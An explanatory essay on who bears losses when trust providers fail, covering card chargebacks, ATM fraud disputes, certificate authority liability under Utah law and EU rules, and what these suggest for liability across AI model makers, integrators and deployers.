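# Who pays when a trust provider fails: liability rules in digital certificates, eIDAS and card payments, and their lessons for AI model supply chains

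## How layered trust systems work and what liability rules are meant to do

Liability rules determine who must pay when one party's conduct causes another a loss. They are hardest to design where many firms depend on one another, because a failure at one firm can cost money to people who have never heard of it. Web security, card payments and artificial intelligence (AI) all work through such chains of firms. Near the start of each chain is an upstream provider, a firm whose product others build on or rely on. The people at the far end cannot inspect that product and have to trust it. Lawyers mostly ask whether those people get their money back, while economists tend to ask whether the prospect of paying makes the upstream firm more careful.

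### Three chains

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser has to check that the server belongs to the bank. It does this using a digital certificate, a small file that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. The bank gets the certificate from a certificate authority (CA), a firm that checks whether the applicant controls the name and then signs the file. Each browser vendor keeps a list of the CAs it accepts. If the signature traces back to a CA on the list, the browser encrypts the connection without alerting the user. Otherwise, it shows a warning.

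The website has a contract with its CA, and the CA has accepted the browser vendors' conditions for a place on their lists. The user has a software licence from the browser vendor and perhaps an account with the bank, but usually no contract with the CA. Lawyers call the user a relying party, meaning someone who acts on a certificate that someone else bought. The bank may also have no contract with the CA that signs a certificate for its site. Any CA on the list can technically sign a certificate for any name, so a thief may obtain one for the bank's site by deceiving or hacking a CA in another country.

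A card payment involves a cardholder, the cardholder's bank (the issuer), a merchant, the merchant's bank (the acquirer) and a network such as Visa or Mastercard. The merchant sends the card details to the acquirer, the network passes them to the issuer, and the issuer approves or refuses the payment. The money later travels the other way, less fees. The cardholder has a contract with the issuer, the merchant has one with the acquirer, and both banks have agreed to the network's rules, but the issuer and the merchant have no contract with each other. If a merchant lets thieves copy its customers' card numbers, the issuers must refund the fraud and replace the cards. Because the merchant's acquirer is bound by the same rules as the issuers, the network can move the loss along this chain of contracts, which has no counterpart on the web.

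The AI supply chain is newer and less settled. A model maker trains a foundation model, a general-purpose system that other firms adapt. An integrator builds the model into a product, such as a tool that ranks job applications. A deployer, here the employer, uses the tool. The chain ends with the applicant whom the tool ranked last. The maker's terms of service bind the integrator, and the integrator's sales contract binds the employer, but the applicant has no contract with any of them. One company sometimes fills two or three of these roles. A customer who uses a bank's chatbot does have a contract with the bank, but hardly ever with the model maker.

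### Who pays first and who bears the loss

The firm that compensates a victim does not necessarily bear the final loss. A cardholder who finds a fraudulent purchase on a statement gets the money back from the issuer. The issuer may then reverse the payment under the network's rules in a chargeback, which moves the loss to the acquirer and usually on to the merchant. The initial refund determines how quickly the victim gets help, but the incentive to prevent further losses falls on whoever finally bears the loss.

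A firm that pays a victim in full may be unable to recover the share another firm owes. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit dealt with the barge *Anna C*, which broke loose in New York harbour in January 1944, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with a cargo of flour. Two men from a tug had carelessly reset her mooring lines. One worked for the tug's owner, Carroll, and the other for the Grace Line, which had chartered the tug. The judges meant the two firms to split the collision damage equally, but the barge's owner could collect all of it from the Grace Line, which would then have to claim half back from Carroll. Shipping law limited Carroll's total liability to a fund. If the fund was too small, the judges noted, the Grace Line would not recover the full half, so the limit would shift part of Carroll's share to the Grace Line.

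Most of the important rules for trust providers are variations on a few legal concepts, which one hypothetical case can illustrate. Suppose a certificate authority (CA) issues a certificate for a bank's website to a thief, who uses it to steal €50,000 from one of the bank's customers.

Under *negligence*, the customer wins only by proving that the CA took too little care, for instance that it never checked who controlled the bank's domain name. *Presumed fault* reverses the burden of proof, so the CA pays unless it proves that it did the check properly. This makes a large practical difference because the evidence is in the CA's own logs. Under *strict liability*, the CA pays even if its staff did everything right. *Recourse* is the right of a party that has paid to recover the money from someone else in the chain. For example, the bank refunds its customer and then claims the €50,000 from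 the CA. A *liability cap* limits what a party must pay. If the bank is the CA's client and their contract limits claims to €1,000 per certificate, the bank bears the other €49,000.

The customer's loss is also a *pure economic loss*, meaning lost money that does not result from injury or property damage, and much liability law does not compensate for it. If the thief had used a false certificate to tamper with a hospital's infusion pump, the injured patient would have had an easier claim. Victims of bad certificates and stolen card numbers typically lose only money and have no contract with the firm that failed, so ordinary accident law may give them nothing unless a legislature, a court or a card network makes a special rule.

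### Hand's formula and Calabresi's least-cost avoider

*Carroll Towing* is famous for the test Judge Learned Hand used to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless. The bargee, the man in charge of the barge, had gone ashore 21 hours before the accident. Nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and two tugs with pumps could have kept the barge afloat if someone had. Hand reasoned that an owner's duty depends on the probability *P* of an accident, the size *L* of the resulting injury and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. A person who skips a precaution is liable if *B* is less than *P* multiplied by *L*. Hand put no figures into the formula. He reasoned that careless work by others was foreseeable in a crowded wartime harbour where crews moved barges constantly and hastily, so the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours. The owner therefore bore a third of the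 damage from the sinking. The first use of the formula reduced a victim's compensation, whereas writers on technology now mostly apply it to the firm that caused the harm.

Hand's test considers one party at a time. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi compared parties and proposed placing the loss on the "least-cost avoider", the one that could have avoided the accident most cheaply, regardless of moral blame. The Federalist Society's short explainer *best cost avoider* gives the example of a household beside a polluting factory. If moving the household costs less than any other remedy, the household is the best cost avoider, even if it did nothing wrong. When nobody can tell who the cheapest avoider is, Calabresi and Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972) proposes placing the loss on the party that can most easily bargain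 to shift it to the cheapest avoider. A card network's member banks fit that description fairly well because they share one rulebook, but a person looking at a browser window does not fit it at all.

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin applies the idea of the cheapest avoider to AI and concludes that developers should carry more of the burden. Htin argues that building interpretability into a model during training costs far less than having every downstream user supervise it. A hospital may buy a diagnostic tool precisely because it detects patterns clinicians cannot see, so they cannot check its output however much the hospital spends. Htin gives no cost figures for the comparison, and concedes that testing a network of billions of parameters for every rare failure is extremely hard and that developers cannot monitor countless deployments. The proposal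 gives separate duties to developers and deployers, which is sensible but no longer singles out one cheapest avoider.

That difficulty applies generally. The Harvard economist Steven Shavell points out in *Liability for Accidents* (2005) that the idea of a least-cost avoider assumes either party could prevent the accident alone, with a fixed amount of care. When the safest arrangement needs some care from both, putting the whole burden on one is a mistake.

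### When liability deters

In Shavell's simple model, a firm spends *x* on care, the probability of an accident *p(x)* falls as spending rises, and an accident causes harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimizes the total, *x* + *p(x)h*. A strictly liable firm pays for both the care and the harm, so it chooses that level. A negligence rule gets the same result if the court sets the standard of care at that level, because a firm then pays for the harm, in full, only if it falls short of the standard.

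Some invented figures show how this works and how it breaks down. Suppose a breach at a CA would cost other people €10 million.

| Yearly spending on security | Yearly chance of a breach | Expected loss to others | Spending plus expected loss | Firm's own cost under strict liability with a €3 million cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | 5% | €500,000 | €500,000 | €150,000 |
| €100,000 | 2% | €200,000 | €300,000 | €160,000 |
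| €400,000 | 1% | €100,000 | €500,000 | €430,000 |

The middle row is best for society, and a firm with unlimited strict liability would choose it. With the cap, the firm does better by spending nothing. A negligence rule with the same cap still induces care, because the firm can spend €100,000 and owe nothing more, or spend nothing and expect to pay €150,000. In this example, strict liability stops inducing care once the cap drops below about €3.3 million, while negligence does so only below €2 million.

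A firm that is too poor to pay the damages it owes, known as judgment-proof, is in much the same position as one whose liability is capped. Shavell shows that such a firm takes too little care under strict liability, and also under negligence if its assets fall far enough short of the harm. It also has little reason to insure. Someone with $10,000 who buys $100,000 of cover is paying partly to insure against $90,000 of damages that they could not have paid anyway. Lawmakers can make insurance compulsory, but this helps only if insurers can see how careful the firm is and set premiums accordingly. Otherwise the cover further weakens the firm's incentive to take care. Lawmakers can also make a richer party liable for a poorer one that it controls, as when a contractor is liable for its subcontractors. Some of these richer parties are gatekeepers, which can stop a risky firm by withholding money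 or a service it needs. Browser vendors have that sort of power over CAs, and card networks have it over merchants, whether or not any law makes them liable.

Negligence has its own weaknesses. Under strict liability a court needs to know only the harm, but under negligence it must also decide how much care the firm should have taken and how much it took. The standard cannot cover precautions that a court cannot observe, and much of a CA's or a model maker's security work is of this kind. Negligence also leaves the victims to bear the remaining €200,000 in the table, so the firm's prices omit part of the cost of its activity and people buy too much of the product.

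Markets can sometimes replace liability. Shavell finds that if customers can see how risky each firm is, they add the expected loss to the price, and competition leads firms to take the right amount of care without liability. If customers know only the average risk in an industry, no firm gains by being safer than the rest, and without liability none spends anything on care. Victims who buy nothing from a firm can't reward it for being safe. A website owner choosing a certificate authority is like a customer who knows only the average risk, and people who visit the site buy nothing from the authority.

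In a chain, several firms can contribute to one loss. If strict liability divides the €10 million equally among four firms, each faces only €2.5 million, and the firm in the table again spends nothing. *The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers' Liability* (2014) finds a similar problem with dividing losses in proportion to each party's carelessness, which can prompt firms to free-ride on one another's precautions. Negligence works better in theory, because a firm that fails to meet its standard faces the entire loss when all the others have met theirs.

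### When regulation is needed

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) names four factors that determine whether the threat of damages or direct safety rules will control a risk better. Liability has the advantage when firms know more about their risks than officials do. It can also be cheaper to run, since nobody has to go to court until harm occurs. However, the 2005 survey cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives. Regulation has the advantage when firms could not pay for the harm they might do, or when victims are unlikely to sue.

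Victims of a failed trust provider often will not sue because they cannot trace the loss. A person whose password a thief intercepted with a false certificate may never learn that a certificate was involved. Courts could in principle make up for this by raising damages. If injurers pay only one time in four, fourfold damages restore their incentive to take care. But higher damages have little effect on a firm that could not pay even the single amount. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) concludes that combining liability and regulation is generally better than relying on either alone, because regulators know too little and too few injurers are sued.

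### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

The right rule also depends on how the efforts of different parties combine. The economist Hal Varian distinguished three cases in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), using the example of a city's defence. With *total effort*, safety depends on the sum of everyone's work, like the strength of a wall that many people build together. With the *weakest link*, it depends on the lowest point of the wall. With *best shot*, it depends only on the highest of several walls.

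Under total effort or best shot, if parties choose their own level of effort, the one with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and the others free-ride. Under the weakest link, the party with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level for everyone, since it is pointless for the others to do more. When parties have different costs, adding more parties makes a total-effort system safer and a weakest-link system less safe.

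Varian shows that under total effort, making the party with the lowest costs strictly liable for everyone's losses is enough, which is Calabresi's answer. This fails under the weakest link, because a party that knows it will be fully compensated has no reason to make any effort, and the system is only as good as that party's effort. The rule must instead be negligence, which holds everyone to a standard. In the total-effort case, a party that acts first can also do nothing and leave the work to the one that follows, sometimes even when the first party has more at stake. The system is then never safer than if both had acted at once. Model makers act before deployers, so this may be the part of Varian's analysis that applies most directly to AI.

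The security of a certificate system depends almost entirely on its weakest member, because an attacker can choose whichever trusted CA is easiest to fool. Card payments and AI products depend only partly on theirs. Card thieves look for the worst-protected shop, but issuers' fraud checks catch some of the fraud that shops miss. A harmful AI output may have to get past the maker's training, the integrator's filter and the deployer's staff, in which case one good barrier is enough. But if an attacker can choose among many badly configured deployments, security again depends on the weakest one.

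These conclusions are deduced from assumptions about how firms respond to costs. Shavell describes the 2005 survey as mainly theoretical, and allows that lawsuits may do little for road safety, since drivers already fear being injured themselves. An upstream provider whose failures hurt only strangers has no such fear, so liability ought to matter more in that case, provided that the provider can pay and somebody can trace the loss. Since 1968, card networks, certificate authorities and European trust services have between them operated under nearly every rule described here. Under which of those rules did upstream providers spend more on security?

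## Card and cash-machine fraud, 1968 to 2000: limits on customer losses and the chargeback

Payment cards provide the earliest evidence, because Congress limited American cardholders' losses more than 20 years before anyone sold web certificates. In October 1970 it added two rules on credit cards to its consumer credit law of May 1968. One forbade banks to issue a card to anyone who had not asked for one, and the other limited a cardholder's losses from unauthorized use. Congress gave no reason in either rule, but they make sense together. A thief can take an unrequested card from the post before the addressee knows it exists, so the addressee cannot guard it or report it missing. The issuer decided to send the card and is the only one who can block it.

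### What a customer can lose

Under the U.S. Code, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorized use of a credit card. They owe nothing unless they had accepted the card and the issuer had warned them of the possible liability, told them how to report a loss and provided a way to identify the rightful user. Liability stops once the cardholder has taken reasonable steps to notify the issuer, even if no employee gets the message. State law or the card contract can lower the $50 limit but not raise it.

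In court, the issuer has to prove that the cardholder authorized the charge or, failing that, that the issuer met the conditions for claiming the $50. Crestar Bank sued a customer, Eric Cheevers, for a balance of $4,231.76 plus interest, and he denied making most of the charges. The D.C. Courts found for him because the bank had not met this burden. They also held that he kept this protection even if he had not used the formal procedure for disputing a bill.

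Congress created the procedure for disputing billing errors in 1974, in the Fair Credit Billing Act. Under the U.S. Code's *Correction of billing errors*, the cardholder must object in writing within 60 days after the issuer sends the statement. The issuer must acknowledge the letter within 30 days. Within two billing cycles, and at most 90 days, it must either correct the bill or investigate and explain why the bill is right. Until then it may not try to collect the disputed amount or report it as overdue, though it may count the amount against the credit limit. An issuer that breaks these rules forfeits up to $50 of the disputed amount.

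Besides theft, the act's definition of a billing error covers goods that the buyer did not accept or that never arrived. The issuer may not reject a complaint of non-delivery until it has determined that the merchant sent the goods. Card issuers thus became responsible for investigating failures by shops with which they had no contract.

Debit cards needed separate rules because a thief who uses one takes money that is already the customer's. A statute of November 1978, now in the U.S. Code's *Consumer liability* section, put the burden of proof on the bank, as with credit cards, but made the customer's share depend on how quickly they report the loss. Regulation E, which implements the statute, sets three tiers in the eCFR's *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*:

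- A customer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of the loss owes at most $50.
- A customer who reports later owes at most $500. That consists of up to $50 for the first two days, plus any later withdrawals that the bank shows a prompt report would have prevented.
- A customer who fails to report an unauthorized withdrawal within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that lists it can lose, without any ceiling, whatever the thief takes after those 60 days and before the report, again if the bank shows that a timely report would have prevented it.

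Suppose a customer discovers on a Monday that her card is missing. A thief withdraws $300 that day and $400 on Friday, and she calls the bank the following Monday. She owes $50 of the first withdrawal. She also owes all $400 of the second if the bank can show that a call by Wednesday would have prevented it. If the thief had taken $600 on Friday, her total liability would have reached the $500 limit. If she had called by Wednesday, she would have owed no more than $50.

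Customers owe more if they report a missing card late, but not if they were careless with it. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, tells banks that even a customer who writes the PIN (the card's secret number) on the card owes no more than one who memorizes it. This split makes sense if, as in Shavell's analysis, both sides need to take some care. The customer is usually the first to notice a missing wallet, while the bank controls nearly everything else. However, the rule also means that careless customers pay very little for the fraud they make possible.

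### How a chargeback moves the loss

These laws settle matters between a bank and its customer. Whether the bank can then recover the money from a merchant depends on the card network's rules. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018), in *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*, set out the procedure that Visa and Mastercard used in the 2010s:

1. The cardholder disputes a charge. The issuer suspends the amount on a credit card bill, or puts money back into a debit account, while it investigates. This credit is provisional.
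2. The issuer either absorbs the loss or starts a chargeback. The network checks the claim against its rules and passes a valid one to the acquirer. If the network rejects the claim, the issuer bears the loss.
3. The acquirer's side returns the money to the issuer and debits the merchant's account. If the acquirer already holds evidence that the charge was good, it can contest the claim itself.
4. The merchant accepts the loss or replies with evidence, such as a signed receipt. The acquirer may advise against replying, and the network may reject the reply.
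5. The issuer accepts the reply or presses its claim. At Mastercard it did so with a second chargeback, which the merchant could take to arbitration. At Visa it sent a notice called a pre-arbitration, and if the merchant rejected that, the issuer had to decide whether to file for arbitration.
6. The network arbitrates and decides which side pays.

If the charge is valid, the issuer can bill the cardholder again. For debit accounts, a bank that takes back a provisional credit must keep honouring the customer's cheques and preauthorized payments for five business days without overdraft fees, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Procedures and Consumer Liability Limits for Unauthorized Electronic Fund Transfers*.

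In some trades, merchants recover much of the money charged back to them by contesting the chargeback. Hayashi and colleagues collected data from the firms that process card payments for merchants. In the year to September 2014, department stores faced chargebacks worth about 8 cents per $100 of sales on Visa and Mastercard signature payments, and lost 4.6 cents after contesting them. Grocers recovered two-thirds of the value charged back to them, but petrol stations recovered only about an eighth. Some cases took more than a year to resolve.

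### One $200 payment in four cases

The table shows who ends up bearing the loss on a $200 credit card payment under the US rules that applied before chip cards, ignoring fees.

| What went wrong | Cardholder | Issuer | Acquirer | Merchant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen card at a shop counter | $0 to $50 | $150 to $200 | $0 | $0 |
| A thief orders by mail or phone | $0 | $0 | $0 | $200 |
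| The cardholder falsely says that an order never arrived | $200 if the merchant can prove delivery | $0 | $0 | $200 if it cannot |
| The merchant goes bankrupt before delivering | $0 | $0 | $200, less anything it recovers | Nothing left to pay with |

In the first case, a thief buys a $200 jacket in a shop. The shop gets the issuer's approval and checks the signature. The issuer has to refund the cardholder and has no ground for a chargeback, because the shop did what the network required. If the shop had skipped the approval, the issuer could have charged the payment back. American issuers generally bore the losses from approved in-store fraud until October 2015, when the networks moved counterfeit losses to merchants that had not installed chip terminals.

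The second thief reads a stolen card number over the phone to a mail-order firm. The networks generally make the merchant pay for such fraud, so the firm returns the $200 and loses the jacket. If the firm paid $120 for the jacket, the fraud costs it $120 plus postage. The cardholder normally owes nothing, because a phone order has no signature to check and the issuer can hardly claim to have provided a way to identify the user.

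Calabresi's test does not clearly support this rule. The firm can delay the parcel or refuse an odd delivery address, but the issuer knows the customer's real address and buying habits, and it has little reason to use that knowledge if the rule returns its money. Among the department stores in the 2013–14 data, fraud chargebacks were about 2 cents per $100 of in-person sales and 23 cents per $100 of remote sales. Part of that gap comes from the rule itself, because fraud that issuers absorb is not recorded as a chargeback.

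In the third case, the cardholder has the jacket but claims that it never came. The 1974 act obliges the issuer to investigate, and the issuer starts a chargeback. If the merchant replies with a signed delivery slip, the issuer can bill the cardholder again. Without a slip, an honest merchant loses both the jacket and the money. If the cardholder had instead denied making a purchase in a shop, the issuer would have had to prove that the purchase was genuine or bear the loss. False claims therefore tend to cost the firm with the worst records.

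In the fourth case, a customer pays a $200 deposit on a sofa due in two months, and the furniture shop goes bankrupt before delivering it. The customer reports that the sofa never arrived, the issuer charges the payment back, and the acquirer has to return the $200. The shop's account is empty, so the acquirer can only claim the money in the bankruptcy, alongside the shop's other creditors. A buyer who had paid cash would have to make that claim themselves.

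By selling the shop a payment service, the acquirer has also guaranteed the shop's deliveries. In an invented example, the shop takes $50,000 a month in card payments and delivers two months later, so it owes its customers $100,000 of furniture at any time. If the acquirer keeps 0.5% of sales, it earns $250 a month, and one failure could cost it 33 years of income from that shop. It therefore has good reason to examine the shop's accounts before signing a contract, to charge more for slow deliveries and to turn some merchants away. It can also hold back part of the takings as a reserve, but keeping 10% of sales for six months would build up only $30,000, less than a third of the exposure.

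Making the acquirer, as the richer party, answer for the shop is one of Shavell's remedies for judgment-proof firms, those too poor to pay for the harm they cause. The card network does not need to know anything about furniture shops, because each acquirer risks its own money on the shops it admits. The idea that acquirers screen merchants for this reason is an inference from who holds the debt. Holding the debt gives them a strong motive to screen, but we cannot infer from it how many bad merchants they kept out before 2000.

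### Disputed withdrawals in Britain and the United States

Cash machines raised a simpler version of the problem because there was no merchant to charge. If a customer denied making a withdrawal, either the customer or the bank had to bear the loss. American and British practice differed on which of them should, and the contrast between the two countries is the best-known comparison in the economics of computer security.

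Most of the evidence comes from the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson. His *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993) draws on interviews with former bank employees and criminals, statements from victims and the technical literature. He did the research as an expert for the customers in an English lawsuit. According to his *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail* (2015), 2,000 people were seeking £2 million in refunds from 13 banks.

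In New York in 1980, Citibank customer Dorothy Judd denied making several withdrawals, and the bank argued that its systems could not be wrong. According to Anderson's *Liability and Computer Security* (1994), the judge rejected this argument because it put "an unmeetable burden of proof" on her. The 1994 journal version of Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* says the federal refund rules followed from this ruling, but Congress had already put the burden of proof on banks in 1978. Anderson also overstates the rule by saying that a bank must refund a disputed withdrawal unless it proves fraud by the customer. The bank only has to show that the customer authorized the withdrawal.

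When customers complained, British banks told them that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them. In June 1992 the responsible minister claimed that errors affected at most two of the three million withdrawals made each day. Under pressure from the lawsuit, the admitted error rate rose in steps to 1 in 34,000, and Anderson's guess was 1 in 10,000. A new banking code then placed the burden of proof on the banks. Anderson calls this change cosmetic, because the banks thought they met the burden by stating that their computers were working and that they knew of no fraud at that place and time.

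A police constable named Munden complained about six withdrawals totalling £460, and his bank's response led to his prosecution for attempting to obtain money by deception. The bank's technical witness had designed the system 20 years earlier and still ran it. The bank had not investigated any of its other 150 to 200 disputed transactions. The court convicted Munden, who cleared his name only on appeal.

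Anderson thinks the British policy made fraud worse by creating a moral hazard, meaning that people became careless or dishonest because someone else would bear the cost. Banks dismissed about 1% of their staff each year for disciplinary reasons, many for petty theft. He estimated that a bank with 50,000 employees could expect staff to steal cards and PINs about twice every working day. Such thefts mostly led to withdrawals near the victim's home. The banks argued that a computer fault would scatter errors across the country, so they took local withdrawals as proof that the customer had been careless. Thefts by their own staff made them more confident in their systems. Dishonest employees knew that the bank would blame the customer, and without central records of complaints, managers could not see the pattern.

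Anderson found that British banks had bought more security equipment than American banks, although he had expected the reverse because American banks bore the losses. British banks handled PINs in hardware security modules, locked-down computers that hide the numbers from the bank's own programmers, while most American banks encrypted PINs in software. In areas with more fraud, such as New York and Los Angeles, American banks put cameras in cash machines to settle disputes.

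Anderson argues that British banks bought the modules so that they could cite them when they fought a customer's claim. That would fit Shavell's observation that a court can only take account of precautions it can see. A firm that has to appear careful will buy visible equipment, whereas one that pays for fraud regardless of its precautions will buy only what saves it money. Of the hundreds of cash-machine failures Anderson documented, only two involved skilled technical attacks. Most came from program errors, intercepted post and theft by staff.

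Later papers turned this into a broader claim. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), says that American banks suffered "much less fraud" while spending less on security than European banks. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), repeat the claim for the United States and Britain, and say more cautiously that the cause "appears" to have been moral hazard. Neither paper gives fraud rates or security budgets for the two countries. Both cite Anderson's earlier work, whose evidence on this point is mainly court cases, interviews and descriptions of equipment.

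A measured comparison would have been difficult anyway, because it would have required counting complaints that British banks were turning away. Anderson's cases came largely through litigation, which tends to involve the worst-run banks and the most aggrieved customers. He was also not neutral, since he worked for the plaintiffs, but that work gave him access to bank documents, and the banks repeatedly had to revise their claims about errors. Moore's *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs* describes the technology in the two countries as "quite similar", which is hard to reconcile with the difference in PIN hardware that Anderson had reported.

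Evidence from other countries is mixed. Norwegian banks also put the burden on customers and denied obvious errors. After thieves stole cards at the University of Trondheim, one of them withdrew 18,000 kroner, although the card's limits should have capped withdrawals at 11,000. The bank refunded the extra 7,000 without explanation and refused to refund the rest. Italy had the worst card forgery, at almost 0.5% of cash-machine turnover, and Anderson attributes part of the problem to machines that were generally offline at weekends. Technical differences like this could also explain some of the gap between Britain and the United States.

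The British banks' main objection to paying disputed claims was that it would bring an avalanche of false ones. Anderson reports that false claims cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year, though that average covers a great many small banks, and a large British bank would have faced a much bigger bill. If the average held for all of the roughly 10,000 American banks in the Visa and Mastercard networks, the national total would be about $150 million a year. Anderson's figures for processing errors imply almost 7 billion American withdrawals a year, so false claims would have cost around 2 cents per withdrawal, which banks could afford.

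The security writer Bruce Schneier argues in *Eliminating Externalities in Financial Security* that credit card issuers built fraud-detection systems because they had to pay all fraud losses above the first $50. This is plausible for fraud in shops but less convincing for phone and mail orders, where issuers could usually pass the loss to merchants.

Moore looks for the same effect in more recent data, from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Reported losses in 2023 were $628 million in categories where banks or other intermediaries usually pay, such as card fraud and phishing, and $11.5 billion in categories where victims usually pay, such as investment scams and fake invoices. Moore attributes the difference to incentives. But the crimes also differ, since scam victims often make the payment themselves, which makes the fraud harder for a bank to recognize. Reporting is also voluntary,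 and victims whose banks have already refunded them have less reason to file a complaint.

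## Web certificates and digital signatures, 1995 to 2010: authorities that disclaimed liability

In the United States, a bank that wants to hold a customer to a disputed card payment must show that the customer authorized it. The first American law on digital signatures presumed instead that a signature was authorized.

A digital signature is a code that a person attaches to an electronic document using a secret number, the private key. Anyone can check the code with the matching public key, but the check proves little unless the reader knows whose key it is. A certificate from a CA links the public key to its owner. Lawmakers in the 1990s wrote their rules for people who would sign contracts and official filings this way.

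### Utah's recommended reliance limits

Utah passed its Digital Signature Act in March 1995 and rewrote much of it a year later. Certificate authorities did not need a licence, but the Act limited the liability of those that had one. *Misplaced Priorities* (Biddle, 1996), a critique by a law student in San Diego, explains how the limits worked.

Each certificate carried a "recommended reliance limit", the largest sum that the CA advised anyone to risk on it. Suppose a CA issues a certificate with a $10,000 limit to an impostor, who uses it to order $40,000 of machinery and vanishes. The CA owes the seller at most $10,000 if it skipped an identity check that the act required, and nothing if it did everything the act required and was fooled anyway. The seller cannot claim lost profits.

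A licensed CA also had to post a guarantee, either a bond or a letter of credit, from which victims could collect. The 1995 act set the amount at the largest reliance limit on any of the CA's certificates or 35% of all the limits added together, whichever was greater. A CA with 1,000 certificates at $10,000 each needed a $3.5 million guarantee. That October, a representative of the title business warned the drafting committee that the cost could keep title companies out of the market. Alan Asay, the act's main drafter, said there was no industry record on which to base the percentages and suggested halving them. The committee decided to let regulators set the amount.

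Biddle worried most about the theft of a CA's private key, which would let a thief forge certificates in anyone's name. In the example above, the victims would have $3.5 million to share, however much they had lost. Biddle expected any sensible owner to run the CA through a company with few assets beyond the guarantee, which would then cap everything the CA could owe. The owner would be deliberately creating the kind of judgment-proof firm that Shavell described.

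Key owners had to take reasonable care of their private keys, and if a hacker copied one, a court would still presume that the owner had signed whatever the hacker signed. Biddle read Utah law as requiring "clear and convincing" evidence to overturn this presumption. A consumer could lose an unlimited amount this way, compared with at most $50 on a stolen credit card. The act was also easier on CAs than the law is on notaries. A notary who certifies a forged signature generally has to prove that they took care, but the victim of a false certificate had to prove that the CA had been careless.

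The drafters argued that owners can nearly always keep a key safe, whereas nobody can stop a forger from imitating a handwritten signature. They also said uncertainty about legal risk was one of the main things deterring firms from becoming CAs. Biddle conceded that a $50 limit might make people careless with their keys, and that a CA, unlike a card issuer, earns nothing from each transaction and cannot set a credit limit. But keys can also leak through bad software, which the owner can do little about. In September 1995 two Berkeley students found a flaw in Netscape's browser that let them break its encryption in seconds. Biddle wanted compulsory insurance for CAs, with a state pool until private insurers were ready, and caps on consumers' losses that rose from $500 for ordinary carelessness to $5,000 for recklessness.

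Several states considered copying Utah, and Washington did so in 1996. The Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report* describes the same cap on liability at the reliance limit. Utah repealed its own act in 2006. The National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20* attributes the repeal to new laws in 2000 that accepted electronic signatures of every kind, and to the technology never having caught on in the state. Liability was probably not the main cause of the failure, but the limits, which the drafters had defended as a way to get a CA industry started, were not enough to do so in Utah.

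### Presumed fault in Europe, for some certificates

The European Union's *Directive 1999/93/EC* (1999) put the burden of proof on issuers of "qualified" certificates, which identified a person and came from an issuer that met the directive's standards for staff, systems and record-keeping. Under Article 6, if the contents were wrong when the issuer signed the certificate, it had to compensate anyone who had reasonably relied on them, unless it proved that it had not been negligent. The same rule applied if it failed to record that a certificate had been revoked.

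The directive did not require the victim to have a contract with the issuer, and it did not limit "damage" to injury or broken property. It also required issuers to keep records for use in court.

Issuers could still limit their liability, much as in Utah, by stating in a certificate the maximum value of the transactions it covered. If someone relied on a certificate with a €10,000 limit for a €50,000 order, the issuer was not liable for damage caused by exceeding the limit. The wording leaves it unclear whether the victim could still claim the first €10,000. Issuers also had to hold enough money to bear the risk of damages, for example through insurance, but the directive set no minimum amount. Each country then wrote these minimum rules into its own law. Ireland's version, in the Irish Statute Book, keeps the presumption of negligence and adds a duty to take reasonable steps to make the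 certificate accurate.

Article 6 did not cover ordinary website certificates, because they identify a server, whereas a qualified certificate had to name a signatory. The directive left the liability of other issuers to national law, and *Certificate Authority Collapse* (Arnbak and van Eijk, 2012) describes the website certificate market as largely unregulated worldwide. A firm that sold both products therefore faced presumed fault for its qualified certificates, while its liability for website certificates depended mostly on terms it had written itself. The European Union later kept presumed fault for qualified providers in Article 13 of its eIDAS regulation.

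### What a website visitor had supposedly agreed to

CAs wrote two kinds of document for people they had never dealt with: a certification practice statement, which describes how the CA checks applicants and runs its systems, and a relying-party agreement, which sets conditions for anyone who uses its certificates. Steven Roosa, a lawyer, and Stephen Schultze studied examples of both in 2010, and Roosa summarized their findings in Princeton CITP's *The Flawed Legal Architecture of the Certificate Authority Trust Model*. Under these documents, users had to decide for themselves whether it was reasonable to trust a site, be familiar with the cryptographic software and processes involved, and cover the CA's costs if other people sued it.

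Starfield Technologies' *SSL Certificate Service Relying Party Agreement* takes effect as soon as someone validates, or tries to validate, a signature using a Starfield certificate. Browsers do this automatically before showing a page, so under the agreement's terms a visitor accepts it by opening a website that uses a Starfield certificate.

Suppose a careful shopper in 2010 wanted to do what these documents asked. One reader of Roosa's post traced the route to VeriSign's terms, which took three clicks in Internet Explorer. In Firefox the whole task would have gone roughly like this:

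1. Click the padlock, then "More Information", "View Certificate" and the "Details" tab.
2. Select VeriSign in the chain of certificates and open the "Subject" field. One line contains the address of the terms, which is not a link, so copy it into the browser.
3. Find the right document. Arnbak and van Eijk note that a CA's website may hold dozens, with separate contracts for different types of certificate.
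4. Read the agreement and the practice statement, and judge whether the CA's checks are good enough for this purchase.
5. If they are not, leave the site, or delete the CA from the browser and get a warning on every other site that depends on it.

Even an expert could not complete the fourth step, because a practice statement describes procedures and outsiders cannot see whether the staff follow them. Hackers broke into VeriSign's corporate network in 2010, but the public learned of it only in February 2012, when Reuters found the disclosure in a filing to securities regulators. VeriSign said it had no sign that the intruders had reached its certificate systems, but a shopper could not have checked that. The shopper would also have to start again whenever a site used a different CA.

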